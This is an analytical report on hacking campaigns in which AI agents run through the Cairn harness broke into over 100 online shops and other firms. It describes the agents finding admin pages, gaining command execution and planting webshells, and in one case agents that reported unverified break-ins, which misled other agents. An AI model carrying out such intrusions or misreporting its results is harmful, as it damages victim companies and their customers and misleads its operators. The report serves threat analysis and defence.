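The agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. NorForge estimated a success rate of about 10%, which is consistent with either count of attempts. Projects still running when NorForge made its count would lower the rate, but not by much if only about 55 were running at once.

The hacker could tolerate a 90% failure rate because they didn't need to get into any particular shop. On average, the agents broke into about five new companies a day.

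According to Radar Digital, the 23-hour figure is the average for AIA0001's successful projects, so it doesn't include the time the agents spent on sites they never got into. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn* ("Inside Cairn"), an article on an Italian security blog, writes that the agents explored sites for hours and sometimes for days. A few very long projects could have raised the average well above the time that most break-ins took.

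In the panel data, a project counted as a breach when its agents reported reaching the goal. For the US retailer in NorForge's diagram, reaching the goal meant getting a webshell. The hacker's access through it would depend on how the retailer had set up its systems. Some web servers can read the customer database or change the checkout page, while others hold little more than product pictures.

"Breached" is therefore best taken to mean that the agents reported gaining control of some part of a company's website or of a connected system. It doesn't mean that the hacker took customers' data, or that the part was important to the company. If AIA0001's projects shared a standard text, they also shared a standard of success, so adding up AIA0001's successes makes more sense than adding up those of every hacker NorForge saw.

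The test orders fit Fagerland's view that the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to make money from it later. A criminal who only wanted to use other people's servers would have little reason to care whether a checkout worked. Webshells fit too, because an intruder can use them to get back in weeks later.

The two obvious ways to profit from this kind of access are to plant skimmers on the shops' checkout pages and to sell the access to other criminals, who commonly buy it. The evidence doesn't favour either one. The campaign was only three weeks old when Reuters made its count, so the hacker may not have tried to profit yet. Any such attempt could also have taken place outside Cairn, where Fagerland would not have seen it.

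### The intrusion that impressed Fagerland

Fagerland told Reuters that some of the agents' techniques were impressive, and described one break-in at a big company. The agents first examined the company's main public application and found no way in. They then searched digital records for other systems connected with the company, and found an administration page open to the internet. The page had a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported that they had used the flaw to make the server run their commands.

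Human attackers do the same. A company usually guards its main website best, so a patient intruder looks for a system its staff have neglected. Notably, the agents changed direction without being given a new target. Cairn makes this easier because the goal stays the same and any agent can pursue it through a system the hacker never mentioned.

"It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said, using a dismissive term for people who run ready-made attack tools without understanding them. His assessment seems fair for this break-in, though the account of the last step relies on what the agents reported. Even if they were wrong about that step, they still found the second system and recognised that it might be vulnerable.

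Fagerland picked out this break-in because it was unusual, and many of the 100 or so break-ins were probably more routine. Fadda sums up the agents' methods as two long-established kinds of attack on websites and "a pinch of luck".

Persistence may have mattered as much as ingenuity. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in the university attacks Amazon studied, the agents failed for a day before they got in. Few human hackers would spend a day on one medium-sized shop with a one-in-ten chance of success, but the hacker behind AIA0001 could leave agents working on dozens of shops at once and come back when they had finished.

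### How much the human did

Fagerland presented the case to Reuters as proof that commercially available AI agents can carry out a complex intrusion from start to finish without human intervention. Reuters wrote that the hacker had left the work "almost entirely" to AI. Fadda goes further, writing that no human operator steered the attack after the hacker pressed enter.

Fagerland's claim is about what agents are able to do, so a single break-in without human help would be enough to support it. Fadda's claim is about the whole campaign, and would be wrong if the hacker had helped with even a few of the projects. Dividing the work into four parts makes either claim easier to judge.

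| Part of the work | Who seems to have done it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A person set the criteria, and software applied at least some of them | The description of the shops in the typical task |
| Setting goals | A person, probably once for many projects | The short standard instructions in Chinese |
| Giving hints | A person, if anyone did | Cairn accepts hints, but it is unclear how often this hacker gave any |
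| Carrying out the intrusion | The agents | The findings and plans they recorded on the board |

A person almost certainly decided to attack online shops in these four countries, and probably chose the traffic range. Software then checked the shops and passed them to Cairn. The hacker may not have known the names of most of the companies until the agents got in. However, the panels show only the finished list, not how the hacker compiled it, so this stage may have involved more manual work than the tasks suggest.

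The goals are the clearest human contribution on the panels. The hacker told the agents what to achieve and which methods to prefer. The advice on methods matters for the claim that the agents were autonomous, because someone who knows which weaknesses are common in online shops can save them a lot of searching with one sentence. Nobody has run the same agents against the same shops without this advice, so it is hard to say how many of the break-ins depended on it.

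The most important uncertainty is how much the hacker helped the agents with hints. An operator who reads the board and suggests a new approach is taking part in the attack, even if the agents do everything else. But the number of projects limits how much of this the hacker can have done. With 57 new sites a day, spending five minutes on each would have taken almost five hours, so one person could not have closely supervised all of these attacks.

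But the hacker could have concentrated on the promising projects. Only about five projects a day succeeded, and one person could have spent an hour on each. So the scale of the campaign shows that most of the attempts ran largely unattended, but most of the successes may not have. Cairn stores hints separately from the agents' own findings, so anyone with a copy of the boards could settle the question by counting how many of the successful projects contained a hint.

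As far as the panels show, the agents carried out the intrusions. They decided what to examine, tried possible ways in, interpreted the results and judged when they had reached the goal. In the break-in that impressed Fagerland, they also found the system they got in through. This work has traditionally required the most skill and time in a hacking operation, so Reuters' "almost entirely" is a reasonable description of the agents' share of the hacking. "Without human intervention" is accurate only for the period between the hacker's instructions and the agents' report of success, and only for projects without hints.

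The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a separate case in which people were more closely involved and approved what the AI did. The attackers were ransomware affiliates, criminals who use a ransomware group's software to extort companies in return for a share of the money. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, compared with more than 1,200 sites in AIA0001's campaign.

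The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the criminals had different aims and may have worked for different lengths of time. But they are consistent with a trade-off. Someone who has to approve an agent's steps can run only a few attacks at once, but is more likely to stop the agent before it makes a damaging or conspicuous mistake. An extortionist already inside a valuable company has more reason to be careful than the hacker behind AIA0001, who had a long list of interchangeable targets and could lose some of them without much harm to the campaign.

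### The models

Claims Journal reports that the campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. DeepSeek's products are language models, whereas Claude Code is a harness that normally runs Anthropic's Claude models but can also run other companies' models.

The hacker may have used Anthropic's software without using any of its models. Fadda lists two of the names that NorForge found for the agents' workers, the programs that carry out individual tasks. One name combines Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the other combines DeepSeek with the reseller OpenRouter. The simplest interpretation is that both workers ran on a DeepSeek model, and that Claude Code only supplied the tools for one of them.

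According to Fadda, Fagerland treats these names as clues and can't confirm which models did the work. This caution is justified, because an operator can switch a worker to a different model without changing its name. Billing records from the companies that supplied the models would be much better evidence.

The answer affects who could have stopped the attacks. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse to hack websites and can close the accounts of people who misuse it, but neither measure has much effect if Claude Code is sending its requests to another company's model. DeepSeek has even less control over V4.1 Flash. Anyone can download the model and use it commercially, as Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. DeepSeek can't take back copies already downloaded. If the hacker went through OpenRouter, that company could have closed the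 account, but the hacker could then have looked for another supplier. Radar Digital's article includes responses from three of the victims, but none from Anthropic or DeepSeek.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 9 September, 16 days before the campaign began. Franzen reports that DeepSeek designed the model to make rereading long texts cheap. Outside peak hours, the company charged $0.15 per million tokens for text the model was reading for the first time, and a fiftieth of that for text it had processed recently. This suited the hacker's work because agents on a long project reread much of the same material, including the earlier entries on Cairn's board. The low price helps explain how the hacker could afford to let more than 1,000 attacks run for so long when most of them failed.

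### The other hackers

Two of the other hackers Fagerland watched, the one who stole credit card data and the one who tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, had more immediate plans for making money. At least one hacker outside AIA0001 was also a little more discreet and gave projects names that didn't reveal the targets, although the panel was still open. Attackers also use Cairn against targets other than online shops, and Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers break-ins in the semiconductor and defence industries and at civic organisations.

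## How the findings reached Reuters and the victims

Fagerland gave Reuters the report on the hacker before NorForge published it on 19 October. The early copy gave Reuters time to check the findings and contact the companies involved. Security companies often share reports early with journalists who agree to hold the story until a set date. Raphael Satter, who wrote the Reuters story, had also covered Gambit's August investigation of the hackers who used Cursor.

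Satter describes the work of the two security companies separately. Gambit's September findings appear as background near the end of the Reuters story. Satter gives the number of companies breached as 25, compared with "at least 27" in Gambit's report, and doesn't explain the difference.

### From unnamed victims to named ones

NorForge's report names no victims. Snorre Fagerland writes that the panels expose so much about the targets that NorForge had to redact a great deal and would withhold the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down. Naming a company whose site still had a webshell on it would have shown other criminals a site they could already get into.

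Reuters identified the victims through its own review of the hacker's Cairn activity. It calls this review independent but doesn't say how its journalists saw the data. They may have opened the panels, using addresses from Fagerland or from their own search, or they may have read copies that NorForge had saved. If they opened the panels, they would have seen the evidence firsthand, as NorForge had, rather than depending on NorForge to have saved everything that mattered. Their count of attempted break-ins probably included newer data than NorForge's, but they could have got that data either way.

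In their review, the journalists would probably have noticed if the targets were not real companies, or if the panels held far fewer attacks than Fagerland counted. But they read the same entries as Fagerland, and the agents wrote those entries. If an agent reported planting a webshell that didn't exist, Fagerland and Reuters could both have counted that site as breached.

NorForge's direct checks on victims' websites are more useful here. An article on a Taiwanese news site, *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* ("Hackers use AI agents to break into websites; more than 20 Cairn panels expose records") (林, 2026), describes one of them. Fagerland picked a task that the panel showed as completed, went to the website of a large supplier of hardware parts, and found that the backdoor page the agents had recorded still opened. For that one company, this is good evidence that the agents' report was true.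 It also shows that the supplier had not cleaned its site by then, either because it didn't know about the break-in or because it hadn't yet acted.

林 adds that in some of the tasks on the panels, the agents stopped once they had confirmed a weakness, while in others they tried to gain access that the hacker could use later. A company can therefore appear next to a completed task even if nobody took control of its website.

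### What the companies answered

Once the journalists had names, they could question the companies, which Fagerland's readers could not do. Five companies responded to Reuters.

| Company | Answer | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Deere, a maker of farm equipment | It had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed" | Which website the agents got into |
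| SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances | The hack hit a standalone site that carried only product support information, and the threat had been contained | When and how the company found out |
| Cummins, a maker of engines | It was "investigating the report of a potential cyber-attack" on a website that an outside vendor operates | Whether a break-in took place |
| Two smaller businesses, which Reuters does not name | They acknowledged being compromised | What the hacker could reach |

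The other victims listed in the Cairn data did not return messages. Cummins spokesperson Melinda Koski gave The Verge a similar answer, 林 reports.

Four companies confirmed an incident, and Cummins confirmed only that it was looking into one. Reuters reports no denials, which is some evidence that the claims are true, because a company about to be named as a hacking victim has a strong reason to object if the claim is false. But the four are a small share of more than 100 companies and may not be typical, since a company that has fixed the problem can answer a journalist more comfortably than one that is still searching for it. Silence is hard to interpret because some companies may have found nothing, others may have followed their lawyers' advice, and a small shop may not have read the message.

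Deere's and SharkNinja's answers are both reassuring. SharkNinja said the site held no customer records, so an intruder would have had none to steal there. Deere's answer is based on what the company found when it looked, so it is only as reliable as Deere's records were complete. An intruder who can run commands on a server can often alter or delete its logs. Deere may well be right, but outsiders can't verify its answer.

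Cummins's answer shows why it can be hard to warn victims. The panel gives a website's address, and the site may carry Cummins's name, but the vendor controls the server. Only the vendor can remove a webshell quickly or read the logs, while Cummins has to answer to the customers who used the site. Warning just one of them may not be enough.

None of the five said who had told them about the break-in. Deere and SharkNinja had already acted when they answered, so they must have known for at least a short time. They could have noticed the intrusion themselves, or first heard of it from NorForge, a hosting company, the authorities or Reuters's request for comment. Cummins's wording, "the report of a potential cyber-attack", suggests that its information came from outside.

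### Evidence of theft

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. The best evidence would be in the victims' server logs, which the victims have little reason to publish, and on whatever machines the hacker used to store any stolen files.

The panel in Snorre Fagerland's redacted picture contained the login for one hacker's data server, so anyone who read the panel could have logged in and looked at the files. In most countries that would be unauthorised access, even if the server belonged to a criminal, and it is much harder to defend than reading a web page that someone has left open. Police with a warrant can go further than a security company or a news agency, so they may be able to establish whether data was stolen, which Reuters could not.

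Companies' legal notices could eventually provide more detail, but probably not for every victim. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed in the United States to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Privacy laws generally require a notice when an intruder obtains personal data. A break-in alone does not trigger either requirement. If SharkNinja's description of its site is correct, the company would probably have nothing to report under either. Many of the 100 or so break-ins could stay out of public records even if every company obeyed the law.

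### How Gambit warned victims of the July–September campaign

Sela writes that Gambit contacted many of the organisations affected by the July–September campaign and took steps to shut down the attacker's infrastructure. Sela thanks the Shadowserver Foundation, Daniel Gordon and other industry partners for their quick help with research, notifying victims and taking down infrastructure, but doesn't say who did what.

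Sela says "many," not all, and gives no number or dates. At least some of this work must have happened quickly, because the report came out a week after the last attacks it documents in detail.

The Shadowserver Foundation is a non-profit organisation that scans the internet every day for machines that are vulnerable or show signs of a break-in. It sorts the results by network and sends them free to the people responsible. Companies and hosting providers that sign up receive reports on the internet addresses they can show they run. National response teams, which coordinate a country's defence against cyberattacks, receive reports on their whole country. Shadowserver can also send other investigators' findings through these channels, so a small security company that finds hundreds of victims in a dozen countries doesn't have to look up a contact for each one, and the recipients already know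 the sender.

The system is weaker for online shops, many of which rent space from a hosting provider. A report about a shop's address may go to the provider, which then has to work out which customer it concerns and pass it on. The national team may also have to do this. Each extra step takes time, and the message can get lost. Contacting the shop directly avoids this, but the shop then has to trust a stranger. An unexpected email that says hackers are in the shop's website and offers to explain more looks a lot like a common type of fraud.

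The details in a warning matter too. The wine retailer's skimmer kept coming back. If its staff had been told only that there was a skimmer on the checkout page, they could have deleted it and reasonably thought they were finished. Gambit had the attacker's tools and logs, so in cases like this it may have been able to tell the victim what else to look for, which someone who finds a skimmer by scanning public websites can't do.

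Taking down the infrastructure was harder than finding it, since the attacker reportedly kept replacing the servers. A takedown interrupts the attacks under way and may cut the attacker off from data collected on the old server. But renting another server takes minutes, so an attacker who is still at large can soon start again.

### What is known about warnings in the September–October campaign

Gambit's notices were about the July–September campaign, and nothing suggests that they covered the companies AIA0001 attacked. Those attacks began after Gambit's report came out. Both hackers went after online shops, so some companies could have been targets in both campaigns, but they would not have learned of the second break-in from a warning about the first.

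Reuters does not report whether NorForge warned the victims, their hosting companies or the authorities, or who alerted the companies that had already cleaned up. Warnings may still have gone out, since security companies often send them quietly and a journalist writing a short news story may not ask about them.

Snorre Fagerland's remark about withholding the addresses until the panels "can be taken down" suggests that NorForge expected a takedown, and that at least some of the panels were still up on 19 October, after he had been watching for more than two weeks. A takedown normally requires someone to complain to the hosting company or go to the police. AIA0001 favoured one hosting company, which could have removed many of its panels at once if it cooperated. Some providers act on such complaints within hours, but hackers tend to seek out those that ignore them.

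Withholding the addresses protects the victims only partly. Amazon's analysts had also found an open panel, so other people could evidently do the same. Any criminals among them could have seen the victims' passwords and the locations of the webshells, as Fagerland did, and might have done more harm than the hacker who ran the panel. This risk is a strong reason to warn victims early.

Warning the legitimate testers who had left their panels open is simpler, because they will want to fix the mistake.

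### Watching and warning

An investigator who can watch a hacker at work has a reason to keep quiet. If victims start removing webshells, the hacker may guess that somebody has been reading the panel, and put a password on it. The investigator then loses sight of the attacks, including future ones on other companies. But each day of silence also does harm, which can be estimated in this case.

If the agents worked at a steady pace, about two-thirds of the break-ins, or nearly 70, happened after Fagerland found the first panels. Fagerland could not have prevented all of these, since some panels turned up later. But successful attacks usually took most of a day, so there was often time to reach a company before the agents got in.

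Warning every target would have meant sending dozens of messages a day, mostly to companies the hacker would never break into. Waiting until the agents reported success would have reduced this to about five a day, which one person could manage, but would have been too late to keep the hacker out. Those warnings could still have prevented most of the harm if the hacker planned to use the access weeks later.

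Security researchers who find a flaw in software customarily tell the maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, often 90 days, and then publish. That custom is of little use here because it is meant for flaws that criminals may not know about yet, and on these panels an attacker was already using the flaw or would be within a day.

Cases involving the police are closer comparisons. In July 2021, criminals used software from Kaseya to spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. *The Washington Post* reported that September that the FBI had obtained a key that would have unlocked the files, but held it back for almost three weeks because it was planning an operation against the gang and didn't want to alert it. The gang went offline before the FBI could act, so the delay achieved nothing. In its operation against another gang, Hive, the FBI gave victims keys while it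 was still inside the gang's network. According to the US Justice Department, agents had access from July 2022 until they shut the network down in January 2023, and in that time they gave keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack.

The Hive case shows that an investigator can sometimes warn victims for months and still keep watching the attacker. AIA0001 looks like a good candidate for the same approach, because its operator seems to have paid little attention to any single shop. Losing one webshell out of 100 would not have been unusual, since shops regularly update their software and change their passwords. Even if the agents had recorded on the panel that a weakness had disappeared, the operator might never have read it.

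Warning everyone on the same day would have been riskier, as would warning a company that then went to the press or demanded to know how a stranger had its passwords. The more people know that a panel is open, the sooner the hacker is likely to hear about it. An investigator could reduce this risk by telling each company only about its own website and leaving out how the information was found, although a vague warning is easier to ignore.

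Taking down the panels is a separate decision, and the case for waiting is stronger there. An operator will almost certainly notice that a panel is gone and can set up another, perhaps with a password. While the old panel stays open, investigators can keep finding new victims to warn. This justifies leaving it up only if somebody is sending those warnings. Otherwise, leaving it up lets the hacker continue and lets other criminals read what is on the panel.

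Once the September–October campaign was in the news on 19 October, the hacker could learn that someone had been looking at the panels, and could lock or move them. Claims Journal reprinted the story for insurers the next day. By then three victims had been publicly named, but the nearly 100 other companies that the agents had broken into could not find out from the press whether they were among the victims.

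Even a direct message may not have helped some victims. Only five of the victims that Reuters tried to reach replied, and a researcher from a small company that most shop owners have never heard of may do no better than a large news agency. National response teams and hosting providers have an advantage because a provider can suspend a website whose owner doesn't respond. Suspension is a drastic step for a shop that depends on online sales, but it does stop a skimmer.

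Companies that have heard nothing can check for themselves. 林 advises businesses in Taiwan to list every administration page reachable from the internet, including pages on sites that suppliers run for them, and to find out who can log in. The article cites as a model a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that requires federal agencies to take the administration pages of their network equipment off the public internet or put a separate access control in front of them. 林 also recommends that companies that hire testers ask what data the testers keep, and cancel the testers' accounts and keys when the work is done.

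## How the two investigations compare

Neither Gambit nor NorForge appears to have said publicly that one hacker ran both campaigns. Snorre Fagerland credits Gambit's report with prompting the search for open panels, but doesn't connect AIA0001 to the attacker Gambit described. Claims Journal's copy of the Reuters story mentions the two cases separately. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* ("AI agents attacked 1,200 sites in four countries and broke into more than 100 companies"), only calls Gambit's campaign "similar". Nobody seems to have ruled out a link either.

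### Was it the same hacker?

In both campaigns, someone wrote short instructions in Chinese and used Cairn to attack online shops, apparently for money. Both campaigns probably used the same language model. Sela reports that Cairn ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the July–September campaign, and the names of AIA0001's workers suggest the same model.

The September–October campaign also began only three days after Gambit published its report. Gambit and its partners had been trying to shut down the attacker's servers, and a hacker who lost some of them could have set up new ones and carried on. The campaign would then seem to have started on 25 September to anyone who found only the new servers, because a fresh copy of Cairn has no record of projects run elsewhere.

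But anyone who wanted to imitate the attacker could also have read Gambit's report. Sela named the three harnesses, matched them to models and put the cost at about $25 a target. Cairn is free, and a skilled person could probably have had it running well within three days. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was new and very cheap, so unrelated hackers starting a large campaign that month could easily have chosen it.

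Chinese instructions and the use of Cairn aren't enough to identify an operator. The operator of the open panel that Amazon found also wrote in Chinese, but was attacking universities. By Zorz's count, Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn.

The models differ in part, but this is weaker evidence against a single hacker than it seems. The other models Gambit found ran with Strix and Hermes, so they would not normally appear in a Cairn panel. Claude Code is a clearer difference, since Sela doesn't mention it, but an operator can add a worker to Cairn without changing anything else about the operation.

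The pace also differed. The July–September attacker launched about 18 Cairn projects a day during the six documented days, compared with AIA0001's 57 new sites a day. The earlier attacker also used Strix reports to start some of the attacks, while AIA0001 seems to have given its agents a long list of working shops. One person could have changed methods, especially after losing a server, but two people working separately would also explain the differences.

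Fagerland also saw another hacker stealing a large amount of credit card data. The July–September attacker stole cards too, but nobody has shown that AIA0001 did. If the July–September attacker was using one of the panels that NorForge found, this other hacker may be a better candidate than AIA0001. Reuters doesn't report what language the other hacker used or which companies lost the cards, so there is little to compare.

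Hunt.io, a company that indexes files attackers leave exposed on the internet, had much firmer evidence in its own case. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) connects five exposed machines to one campaign. Hunt.io's researchers started with the address of a proxy, a relay that hides where traffic comes from, and found it 120 times in files across the five machines. They also found the same accounts in use on different machines, and one machine directed victims' computers to download malicious software from another.

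Hunt.io had written in July about another Chinese-speaking operator who used Claude Code and DeepSeek, but it treats the two cases as separate campaigns, with different infrastructure, tools and targets.

Gambit and NorForge may have the material for a similar comparison. Gambit has the contents of the staging server, and NorForge has seen passwords and server logins that operators typed into their panels. A private password or proxy account in both sets of records would be strong evidence that the same operator ran both campaigns, though two hackers could share a supplier. If both campaigns paid for models through OpenRouter, OpenRouter could check whether the same account paid for both. Neither Gambit nor NorForge appears to have published such a comparison.

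### What the attacks cost

The costs most often cited for the two campaigns, $25 and $50, measure different things, so the earlier break-ins were not necessarily half as expensive.

Fagerland estimated that the September–October campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. That is about $4 for each of the 1,200 sites it tried to break into, or $50 for each of the roughly 100 successful break-ins. About 8% of the attempts succeeded, so the $50 includes the cost of about 11 failed attempts.

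Antipov writes that NorForge had no confirmed bills, so the $5,000 estimate could be far from the true total. If the total was twice as high, each break-in cost $100. But the estimate is plausible if the agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At that model's off-peak prices, $4 buys about 27 million tokens of new input, or about 1.3 billion tokens of input the model has recently processed. Output costs extra.

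The $4 is also an average, and much of the money could have gone to a few long projects. Antipov reports that some projects ran for more than five days, and the agents may have given up on others quickly.

Gambit had better financial records. On 25 August, the attacker's OpenRouter balance showed spending of $7,005.71 over four weeks, or about $250 a day. Over the next three weeks, the agents' logs recorded about twice as many model calls a day. Sela estimates the full cost at $12,000 to $18,000.

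The arithmetic helps explain that range. Spending at double the earlier rate for three weeks would bring the total to about $17,500. A total of $12,000 would mean that the later calls cost only about half as much each, which is possible if the attacker was using cheap models more by then.

The $25 comes from the attacker's review of 101 completed scans. The scans cost $25.46 on average, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31 depending on the target. Together they cost about $2,570, between a seventh and a little over a fifth of Sela's estimated total.

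The $25.46 figure covers only the scan, the stage of an attack that looks for weaknesses. The attacker had to pay for it whether or not it found any, and then pay again for the agents that tried to break in. The $50 figure is the cost of a whole campaign divided by its number of successes.

Gambit contributed to the confusion. The title of its report gives the price as "$25 a target", which is reasonable because each scan has a target. But in the short description for search results and link previews, Gambit wrote that the agents "compromised online retailers for about $25 each", which suggests that $25 was the price of each compromise.

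A fairer comparison would divide the July–September attacker's total spending by the number of companies breached, which is known only roughly. The attacker would have needed to break into 240 to 360 companies to match $50 per breach.

A rough estimate from Sela's totals is that the attacker spent $240 to $520 a day after 25 August, or about $1,400 to $3,100 over the six days from 10 to 15 September. In those six days, the attacker launched 105 Cairn projects, and Gambit counted 27 compromised companies.

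| | July–September campaign | September–October campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated spending on models | $12,000–18,000 in seven weeks | About $5,000 in three weeks |
| Basis for the estimate | Account balance and agents' logs | Fagerland's judgement, without bills |
| Cost per attempt | About $14–30 (six days in September) | About $4 |
| Cost per company breached | About $50–115 (six days in September) | About $50 |

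The figures for the six days are probably too low because they leave out scans the attacker had already paid for in August. If each of the 105 targets had an average scan first, the scans would add about $100 per breached company. But 27 is a minimum count, and some of the spending may have been on companies the agents had broken into earlier.

A break-in may have cost about the same in both campaigns, or several times more in the July–September one. The evidence seems stronger that each attempt cost more in the July–September campaign. That attacker paid for detailed scans and used Claude Opus 4.6, a relatively expensive model, to direct the work, while AIA0001 seems to have relied mainly on a cheap model and accepted a high failure rate.

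These figures leave out servers, proxies and the hackers' own time. Fagerland's estimate may also leave out any AI the hacker used outside Cairn, for instance to prepare the list of shops.

### A server, a panel and an AI company's records

The server Gambit examined held stolen data and spending records, which NorForge didn't have. But an investigator who watches a panel can save a copy of each project before the operator deletes it, and may see an attack early enough to warn the target.

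A panel may be easier for outsiders to tamper with, though. Antipov reports that the open panels appeared to let visitors intervene in the agents' work, but NorForge's researchers chose not to test this. If they did, another visitor could have added a hint or started a project. Tampering is unlikely to explain more than 1,100 similar projects, but the possibility is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single entry.

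AI companies have a third kind of evidence, because they can see what people ask their models to do, even people who never leave a server or panel open. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations in all. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's ability to help with the harm requested, and the actual or possible consequences.

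The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their selection also affects these figures, because they included only banned accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. Someone who hands a whole attack to Claude probably leaves more detail than someone who asks two questions about a password.

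Most of the 832 users were still using AI mainly to prepare. More than two-thirds had Claude help them develop malicious software or other tools, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. In the campaigns Gambit and NorForge describe, by contrast, agents carried out most of the intrusion. The study ended in March 2026, before either campaign began, so this use of agents may have become more common since. Hackers who want agents to do everything may also tend to choose models from companies with fewer controls.

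Anthropic's records would have been of limited use in both cases. The July–September attacker used Claude only with Hermes and reached it through OpenRouter, so Anthropic may not have known which customer sent the requests. The September–October hacker may not have used Claude at all.

An AI company can sometimes fill gaps in what outside investigators see. In a case separate from its work on Cairn, Unit 42 examined the server of a Chinese-speaking hacker who appeared to have used OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. It found no chat logs because the hacker had limited what Codex stored there. OpenAI confirmed from its own records that its safeguards had refused requests. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

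Gambit's investigation could have benefited from the same kind of check. The companies that served the models could compare their records with the logs on the staging server, and might recover some of what the attacker deleted. For NorForge, billing records could replace the $5,000 estimate with an exact figure. A company that only publishes a model for download has no such records.

### The hackers who get noticed

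Both investigations seem to have depended on a hacker's failure to protect a machine. The hackers whom researchers can study in this much detail are therefore more careless than hackers in general, and may differ from them in other ways.

Fagerland allows for this, calling AIA0001 the most active "of the actors that expose their panels". A larger operation could be running behind a password. Fagerland also acknowledges that, for the same reason, the lack of obvious state hackers on open panels is weak evidence that they don't use Cairn.

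The selection matters little for claims about what AI agents can do, but nobody can use open panels to estimate what share of AI-assisted hackers are Chinese-speaking, target shops or want money. Cairn may also look more popular than it is, because a harness that comes without a login is easier to find than one that requires a password.

Researchers' attention also affects how many attacks are documented. Fagerland looked for open panels because Gambit had reported on the tools, and other investigators may have done the same. Four companies documented Cairn attacks within about two months, probably both because use of Cairn was growing and because more people were searching for it.

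The hacker in Unit 42's case was more careful than most, and had emptied some folders after use and turned off some of the logging. But in response to an instruction the hacker sent through the messaging app Telegram, the AI agent Hermes started a file server in the hacker's main folder instead of a separate one. Anyone on the internet could then read the hacker's tools, passwords, target lists and session logs.

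Unit 42 points out that these traces would not have existed if the hacker had done the work by hand. A hacker who delegates more to agents produces more logs and gives the agents more chances to make this kind of mistake. Researchers who study exposed machines may therefore overestimate how much hackers in general rely on AI.

Reports of hacking with AI agents don't always make it look more effective than it is. In Unit 42's case, the agent found possible targets and tried to attack them without further help, but none of its recorded attempts succeeded. The hacker had more success manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. The agent used DeepSeek's models, as did much of the activity that Gambit and NorForge describe. Unit 42's case doesn't contradict their findings, because the targets and methods were different, but it is a reason not to apply AIA0001's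 success rate to other hackers.

In Hunt.io's case, one agent reported a successful break-in without good evidence, and the mistake spread. More than 27 later tests failed, yet other agents kept receiving tasks that assumed the break-in had worked. This happened even though the operator's written instructions required agents to reproduce and check a result before accepting it. A mistake can spread the same way through Cairn's shared board.

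Anthropic's sample has a different bias. It leaves out people who used only other companies' models and people Anthropic didn't catch, but it could still include a hacker with a well-protected server. A pattern that appears in both Anthropic's accounts and the exposed servers is therefore less likely to come from how either group was selected. In one such pattern, hackers use AI inside victims' systems as well as in preparation. Anthropic's researchers saw somewhat more of this in the second half of their study, and it was central to both campaigns.

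### Commercial interests and outside checks

Gambit and NorForge both sell security, and alarming findings can bring them customers. Sela's report advises organisations to adopt security tools that match the speed of AI, and Unit 42's report lists its parent company's products that protect against the attacks. Anthropic's interest is slightly different, since it sells the models and wants to show that it can police their use.

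This is a reason to be more sceptical of headlines and broad conclusions than of specific observations. Gambit's "$25 a company" figure, for example, is more striking in the report's headline than in its body. Either company would take a much bigger risk by inventing victims, who could deny the claim, or by publishing false pictures of a panel that other researchers could find.

Outsiders have confirmed more of the specific claims about the September–October campaign. Reuters reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity and identified victims, four of which acknowledged an incident. Antipov reports that NorForge was working with journalists to notify the affected companies, so the journalists may have been more involved than outside reviewers normally are. The companies' answers are still good evidence, because they could examine their own systems and had little reason to help NorForge.

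These answers support Fagerland's claim that the hacker broke into real companies. They don't confirm the total of more than 100, the $5,000, how little the hacker helped the agents, or that one person or group was behind all 14 panels. Those claims rest mainly on NorForge's analysis, though Reuters could check some of the numbers against the same Cairn records.

Sela describes the best-known victims of the July–September campaign without naming them, so journalists can't easily ask them about the attacks. The Shadowserver Foundation and Gambit's other partners must have seen some of the evidence, but Sela doesn't say that they checked the totals. The skimmers are easier to verify because they were on public websites.

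Greig notes that Amazon's report on Cairn cites Gambit's, but the citation doesn't confirm the number of stolen cards or breached companies. Amazon's own university case makes Gambit's and NorForge's general account of Cairn more credible, but it can't verify either company's count of victims.
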